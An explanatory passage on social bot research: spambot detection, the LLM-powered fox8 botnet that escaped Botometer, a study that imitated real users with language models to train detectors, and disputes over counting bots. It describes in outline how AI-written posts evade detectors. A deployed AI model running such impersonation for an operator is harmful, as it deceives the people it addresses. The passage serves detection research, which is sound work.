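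In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) studied nearly 1,000 bots that a marketing firm had used to promote a candidate for mayor of Rome. Each had a stolen photo, an invented biography and thousands of followers. They posted a few times a day, mostly quotations, songs and videos, but they all retweeted each of the candidate's tweets within minutes. Yang's classifier caught 17% of these bots. Bot or Not? caught 21%, though it caught 95% of another group, which advertised products sold on Amazon.

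People also had trouble recognising the newer bots. The researchers asked 247 Twitter users to classify more than 4,000 accounts, with at least three people judging each one. The users' majority vote was correct for 92% of genuine accounts and 91% of the older bots, which repeatedly tweeted job offers, but for only 24% of the newer bots.

The experiment shows that some bots can fool people, but it is weaker evidence that bots had improved over time. "Newer" refers to a bot's design, and one of the newer groups had an average creation date of 2011, two years before one of the older groups. The researchers also kept only participants who answered at least 70% of the test questions correctly. Those questions included simple spambots, so the selection favoured people who were already good at spotting the older kind.

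The Rome bots were much easier to find as a group than individually. Cresci and his colleagues had developed a method called digital DNA, which represents each account's history as a string with a letter for each type of action. Accounts that share a suspiciously long stretch of letters are probably following the same instructions. The method caught 97% of the Rome bots, and 98% of the accounts it flagged were bots. The test somewhat favoured this method because the researchers had also labelled the bots by comparing accounts with one another.

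Detection research has also shifted toward groups. Cresci classified 236 detectors published since 2010 and found that in 2018, for the first time, more new detectors examined groups than single accounts. Few detectors relied on crowdsourcing. The developers of bots and detectors were responding to each other, as the 2016 article had predicted, but the article's three classes do not show the shift to groups well because they sort detectors by type of evidence. Cresci also sorts them by whether they classify accounts one at a time or together.

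Cresci thought researchers were always a step behind because they built a new detector only after a new kind of bot had caused trouble. He recommended that they create plausible future bots and use these bots to find weaknesses in their detectors.

### Posts written by AI

Large language models removed one of the remaining clues, clumsy or repetitive text. Kai-Cheng Yang and Menczer studied fox8, a Twitter botnet that used a language model to write its posts. Botometer could not distinguish its accounts from human ones. The researchers found the bots through posts that revealed an AI had written them, which a more careful operator could have removed.

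Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, took the approach Cresci had recommended. The team, which included Menczer and Flammini, collected 73,521 messages by 6,326 users of Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. A language model wrote a short description of each user based on up to ten earlier conversations. Another model then imitated the user, writing a reply of about the same length at the point in a discussion where the real user had replied. In half of the conditions, it was also given five similar discussions in which the user had taken part. The researchers replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks, which can reveal AI text, unless the real user had used them.

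The researchers trained classifiers on the real and imitation messages and tested them on users the classifiers had not seen. The best had an AUROC of 0.969 on single messages, while detectors that needed no training scored 0.65 to 0.68. On single posts from fox8, which came from a different platform and different AI models, the trained classifiers reached only about 0.72. But when the researchers averaged the scores of all of each account's posts, the best classifier reached 0.989, because averaging cancels out much of the noise in single posts.

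The method would probably work less well now than the fox8 result suggests. The fox8 bots used earlier language models and had already exposed themselves, as Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge. In their data, messages were harder to detect when they came from the larger of the two models or when the model had seen the user's similar discussions. Averaging also helps less if a person writes some of the account's posts. AI-written text does not prove that an account is a bot, since people also use language models to write posts they publish themselves. The researchers say nobody should use the classifiers to ban accounts automatically.

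Ferrara and colleagues predicted that the arms race would end only when early detection made deception too expensive. Trokhymovych and colleagues produced their imitations with freely available models and ordinary prompts, so a bot operator could do the same cheaply. Their best detector needed about 20 posts from a fox8 account to reach an AUROC of 0.97, and people may already have seen those posts by then.

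## Its influence on research and the dispute over counting bots

Researchers have cited "The Rise of Social Bots" mainly to explain what social bots are and what harm they do. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up study by the same five researchers, cites it for the claim that some social bots manipulate the stock market. The article's only example was the poorly documented Cynk case, so the citation made the claim look better established than it was.

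Bessi and Ferrara's *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (2016) also counted bots, in the US election debate. Ferrara's profile on AnswerThis, a research search site, lists 986 citations for the election study and 895 for the 2017 one. These counts are only a rough guide, because the profile also credits him with 1,827 publications, which probably include other people's work. The research that followed such studies focused mainly on Twitter. *Visual analysis of global research trends in social bots based on bibliometrics* recommends studying other platforms and giving more attention to legal and ethical questions.

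The team's detector, Bot or Not?, later Botometer, let anyone score Twitter accounts without building a classifier. By 2016 it had answered more than a million requests, according to Davis and colleagues. A Google Scholar search for either name returned 918 results in July 2020 and 1,720 in May 2022, including papers that only mention or criticise the tool. Critics of bot counts have mostly targeted Botometer rather than the review. Gallwitz and Kreil, for example, cite the 2016 paper about the tool but not "The Rise of Social Bots".

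Botometer gives each account a score from 0 to 1, which its website shows on a scale from 0 to 5. The developers warned against treating every account above an arbitrary score as a bot, but many researchers did so because they wanted a count. The third version added a "complete automation probability", the estimated chance that an account is a bot, assuming that 15% of all accounts are bots. The fourth, released in 2020, combined classifiers that each specialised in one kind of bot.

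### Two influential estimates

Varol and colleagues estimated that between 9% and 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. They monitored about a tenth of public tweets for three months from October 2015 and kept the English-language accounts that had posted at least 200 tweets in total and 90 during those months. This left about 14 million accounts.

To update the old training data, the researchers took 300 accounts from each tenth of the range of bot scores and labelled all 3,000 by hand with the help of four volunteers. The annotators worked from examples rather than precise instructions and spent about half a minute on each account. When two of them judged the same account, they agreed 75% of the time on average. The researchers then trained several classifiers and chose the cutoff for each that matched the most labels. Training on the old honeypot accounts alone gave the 9% estimate,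 and training on the new labels alone gave up to 15%. The range therefore reflects the choice of training data, not a margin of error.

ISI's *Twitter Bot Analysis Receives Wide Media Coverage* reports that more than 60 news outlets covered the study within three days, and that as many as 48 million of Twitter's monthly users, or 15% of about 320 million, were likely bots. But the 15% estimate came from English-language accounts that posted at least once a day on average, and many monthly users post less often or not at all.

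Bessi and Ferrara estimated that more than 400,000 bots took part in the 2016 election discussion. They searched for 23 hashtags and keywords and collected 20.7 million tweets from nearly 2.8 million users. Twitter's limits on data requests prevented them from testing everyone, so they ran Bot or Not? on the 50,000 most active accounts. It scored 7,183 of these above 0.5. Extending the result to all users, they estimated that bots made up nearly 15% of users and posted about 19% of the tweets.

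More than 98% of those 400,000 bots were therefore extrapolated. Bessi and Ferrara argued that 50,000 accounts were enough to extrapolate from, but a large sample does not help if the most active 2% of users differ from the rest. The estimate could be too high, because Bot or Not? treats heavy posting as a sign of automation. It could also be too low, because Botometer also gave high scores to accounts that hardly posted, as Gallwitz and Kreil later found.

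### From flagged accounts to bots

Even with a good sample, the share of accounts that a detector flags can differ greatly from the share that are bots. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of humans. The table shows the results for 1,000 accounts.

| | If 15% are bots | If 1% are bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots present | 150 | 10 |
| Bots flagged | 135 | 9 |
| Humans flagged | 85 | 99 |
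| Total flagged | 220 | 108 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are bots | 61% | 8% |

The second population has one-fifteenth as many bots as the first, but the detector still flags about half as many accounts. A researcher who treated the flagged share as the share of bots would report 10.8% instead of 1%.

The flagged share is the prevalence times the true positive rate, plus the human share times the false positive rate. Rearranging this gives a correction:

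prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For the first population, this is (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.15, or 15%, and for the second it is (0.108 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.01, or 1%. Both estimates are correct because the error rates used are correct. If the researcher assumed a false positive rate of 9%, the second estimate would be 2.2%, more than twice the true value. A rate of 5%, taken from a different group of accounts, would give 6.8%.

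Varol and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 15% and a false negative rate of 11% on their labelled accounts. A detector with those rates would flag 15% of a population that contained no bots. Correcting their upper estimate of bot prevalence for these error rates gives zero, and correcting their lower estimate gives a negative number. These results are probably too low. The labelled accounts came equally from all parts of the score range, so they included a larger share of borderline cases than Twitter did, and the false positive rate on Twitter was probably lower. An accurate correction would require that lower rate.

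Gallwitz and Kreil call the usual way of counting bots circular reasoning. A classifier makes the fewest errors if it flags accounts less readily where bots are rare, so the best cutoff depends on the prevalence researchers are trying to measure. Botometer's complete automation probability has a similar problem because it assumed a bot prevalence of 15%, a figure taken from the 2017 estimate, which an earlier version of the tool had produced.

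They are right about studies that only count the accounts above a cutoff. When they scored followers of German political parties, 51.8% counted as bots at a cutoff of 0.76 and 67% at a cutoff of 0.5. But researchers can avoid the circularity by choosing any cutoff, checking random samples of both flagged and unflagged accounts from the population they are studying, and using the resulting error rates in the formula. The estimate then depends on how well people can recognise bots. This is a serious limitation, since Twitter users missed most of the newer bots in the 2017 experiment by Cresci and his colleagues.

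### What the critics found

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, used Botometer to score 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. The sample consisted of US and German politicians, bots that mostly identified themselves as bots, and accounts that Varol and colleagues had labelled. They resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots. At a cutoff of 0.76, which an earlier study of German party followers had used, 41% of the flagged accounts were human and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots.

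In a group of 1,000 such accounts, Botometer would flag about 30 of the 150 bots, along with 21 humans. It would therefore put the bot share at about 5% instead of 15%, even though about two in five of the flagged accounts would be human. A strict cutoff can thus undercount bots while still producing many false positives.

Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27.2% of the self-declared bots had scores on both sides of the 0.76 cutoff, so their classification depended on when someone checked. Botometer separated bots from US politicians well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but was less accurate with German politicians, at 0.77. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledged that the fourth version performed better overall, but thought several of their criticisms still applied.

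When Gallwitz and Kreil tested Botometer on members of the US Congress in April 2018, it classified 47% of them as bots at the usual cutoff of 0.5. In May 2019 it flagged only 0.4% of them, but it also flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 35.9% of staff at the German news agency dpa. Gallwitz and Kreil suspected that the developers had added the members of Congress to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the lower figure is weak evidence that Botometer had improved on other accounts, and the added data may also help explain why it did so well with US politicians in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test.

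Their more important test was on ordinary accounts. A 2019 study by Keller and Klinger had reported that the share of bots among followers of German parties rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in May 2019 with the same cutoff, and Botometer flagged 270,572 of 521,991 followers. They sorted the flagged accounts by score, took every 2,500th and inspected the resulting 109. They judged that none of these was a bot, and more than a fifth had tweeted only once.

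They concluded that the best guess for the number of social bots following the parties was zero, but their sample does not support so exact a figure. If it behaves like a random sample, finding no bots among 109 accounts is compatible with about 2.7% of the flagged accounts, or some 7,300, being bots. They did not check unflagged accounts, although in another of their tests Botometer had missed 60.7% of the bots listed in the Botwiki catalogue. But they showed that almost all the flagged accounts they could have expected to be bots were people.

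A second check gave a similar result. Dunn and colleagues had used Botometer in a study of tweets about vaccines and shared their list of 197,971 flagged accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil could examine 121 of these. They found that 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no sign of automation, and that the other five were harmless bots. The people included a paediatrician and a former director at the World Health Organization.

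*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) examined the data that researchers use to train and test bot detectors. In one popular collection, which contains the Rome election bots, a single yes-or-no question can separate the bots from the humans with 98% accuracy. One such question is whether the account has tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, so the word reflects how researchers found them.

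In another collection, classifying accounts only by whether Twitter had verified them was 82% accurate, five percentage points below the best published detector. Its builders had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

Such rules are useless elsewhere, and more complex classifiers also transferred badly. Hays and colleagues trained classifiers on nine of ten collections at a time and tested them on the tenth. They averaged accuracy on bots and accuracy on humans, so guessing would score 50%. The classifiers scored between 52% and 57% in six of the ten tests. The three best scores, from 77% to 84%, came from collections that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. Hays and colleagues did not test Botometer, but because classifiers transfer so poorly, a researcher cannot use error rates from a benchmark to correct a count of, say, German party followers.

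### The reply

In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci and colleagues replied to Gallwitz and Kreil and to Hays and colleagues. They circulated it in 2023, and the journal *Social Science Computer Review* published it online in September 2025. All six authors had a stake in the argument, though that does not make them wrong. Menczer and Kai-Cheng Yang had helped build Botometer, and the other four had helped create the collection with the earthquake problem.

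They object that politicians and other public figures are poor test cases because staff often run their accounts. This objection weakens the Congress result but does not apply to the 109 party followers, whom Gallwitz and Kreil examined because they thought hand-picked lists were unrepresentative.

They also accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of changing their labelling criteria and not publishing rules for them. Besides the automated news accounts, Gallwitz and Kreil labelled some accounts as human even though they post to Twitter automatically from other apps. They describe eight such accounts among the 109 party followers. Even if all eight count as bots, Botometer was wrong about the other 101, more than 90% of the sample.

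Cresci and colleagues have a stronger case when they reject the conclusion that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed". Gallwitz and Kreil tested one detector, and Hays and colleagues tested only supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled accounts. Neither team tested methods that look for groups of accounts acting together. However, many published bot counts relied on Botometer, so the existence of better methods does not make those counts reliable.

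Cresci and colleagues object that a one-question rule fitted to one collection will naturally do well there, so comparing it with a general detector is unfair. But Hays and colleagues say explicitly that their rules would not make useful detectors. They used the rules to expose faults in the data, and Cresci and colleagues accept that the method can do this.

The reply argues that unbiased and complete collections are impossible because one operator's bots resemble one another and nobody can sample undiscovered botnets. This explains peculiarities among the bots well, but it cannot explain the earthquake tweets, which were a peculiarity of the humans. This sampling problem also makes bots harder to count, because researchers who cannot sample hidden bots cannot know what share of them a detector misses.

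Cresci and colleagues also say that Hays and colleagues made old criticisms look new by leaving out earlier work, including a 2020 paper on Botometer's specialised classifiers. But Hays and colleagues cite that paper and say they build on it. They also write that bot researchers do not consider the problem solved, so Cresci and colleagues are unfair to suggest that they portray those researchers as unaware of their field's limits.

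Finally, the defenders note that platforms have removed malicious accounts that researchers identified, and that some of the platforms' own removals have matched researchers' findings. These successes show that detectors can find particular botnets, which is a different task from estimating how many bots a platform has. The two sides give much the same advice on making such estimates. Cresci and colleagues tell researchers to check a subset of results by hand and to report how the count changes with the cutoff, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had also called for manual checks.

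Ferrara reported in the 2022 survey that published estimates of the share of Twitter accounts engaged in some form of spam ranged from about 9% to 21%. These figures roughly agree with the bot estimates but do little to confirm them, since people also send spam.

### The end of free Twitter data

Most of these studies were possible because Twitter let researchers collect data in bulk for free through its application programming interface (API), which programs use to request data. In 2023 the company, by then called X, ended free access. Reddit also restricted access to its data, and Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle, a tool for studying Facebook and Instagram.

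Cresci and colleagues explain that researchers can no longer easily collect new bots to train classifiers on, or run a classifier on many accounts. Botometer relied on the API to fetch an account's recent tweets. The API change also makes old work harder to check. Some collections consist only of account numbers, and Hays and colleagues had already left out two of these because so much time had passed. Bot operators lost much less, since they can run accounts through ordinary phones.

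The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request. TikTok, Meta and Google have set up programmes for this, but Cresci and colleagues describe them as much more limited than the access researchers had before, with opaque and strict application procedures. Mastodon and Bluesky are more open, but they have fewer users and few reliably labelled accounts. The loss of data especially affects estimates of bot prevalence, because correcting a bot count requires fresh samples from the population being studied.

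### Making bots identify themselves

Detection would matter less if bots disclosed that they were bots. Ferrara and colleagues end their article by calling for bots and humans to be able to recognise each other, so that nobody acts on the false belief that they are dealing with a person. Two laws now require some bots to identify themselves, but neither requires people to prove to a bot that they are human.

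California's bot disclosure law, which took effect in July 2019, prohibits passing a bot off as human to deceive someone in California about the content of a message and so influence a purchase or a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. A bot that spreads rumours after a bombing would usually fall outside the law, because its operator is not trying to sell anything or win an election.

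Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act does not depend on such a purpose. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set Article 50 to apply from 2 August 2026.

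The European rule is also narrower in that it covers AI systems rather than automated accounts. The fox8 bots, which used a language model to write their posts, could fall under it. A simple script that retweets a candidate, as the Rome bots did, may not count as AI. California's law might not cover such a script either, because repeating a candidate's real message does not necessarily deceive anyone about its content.
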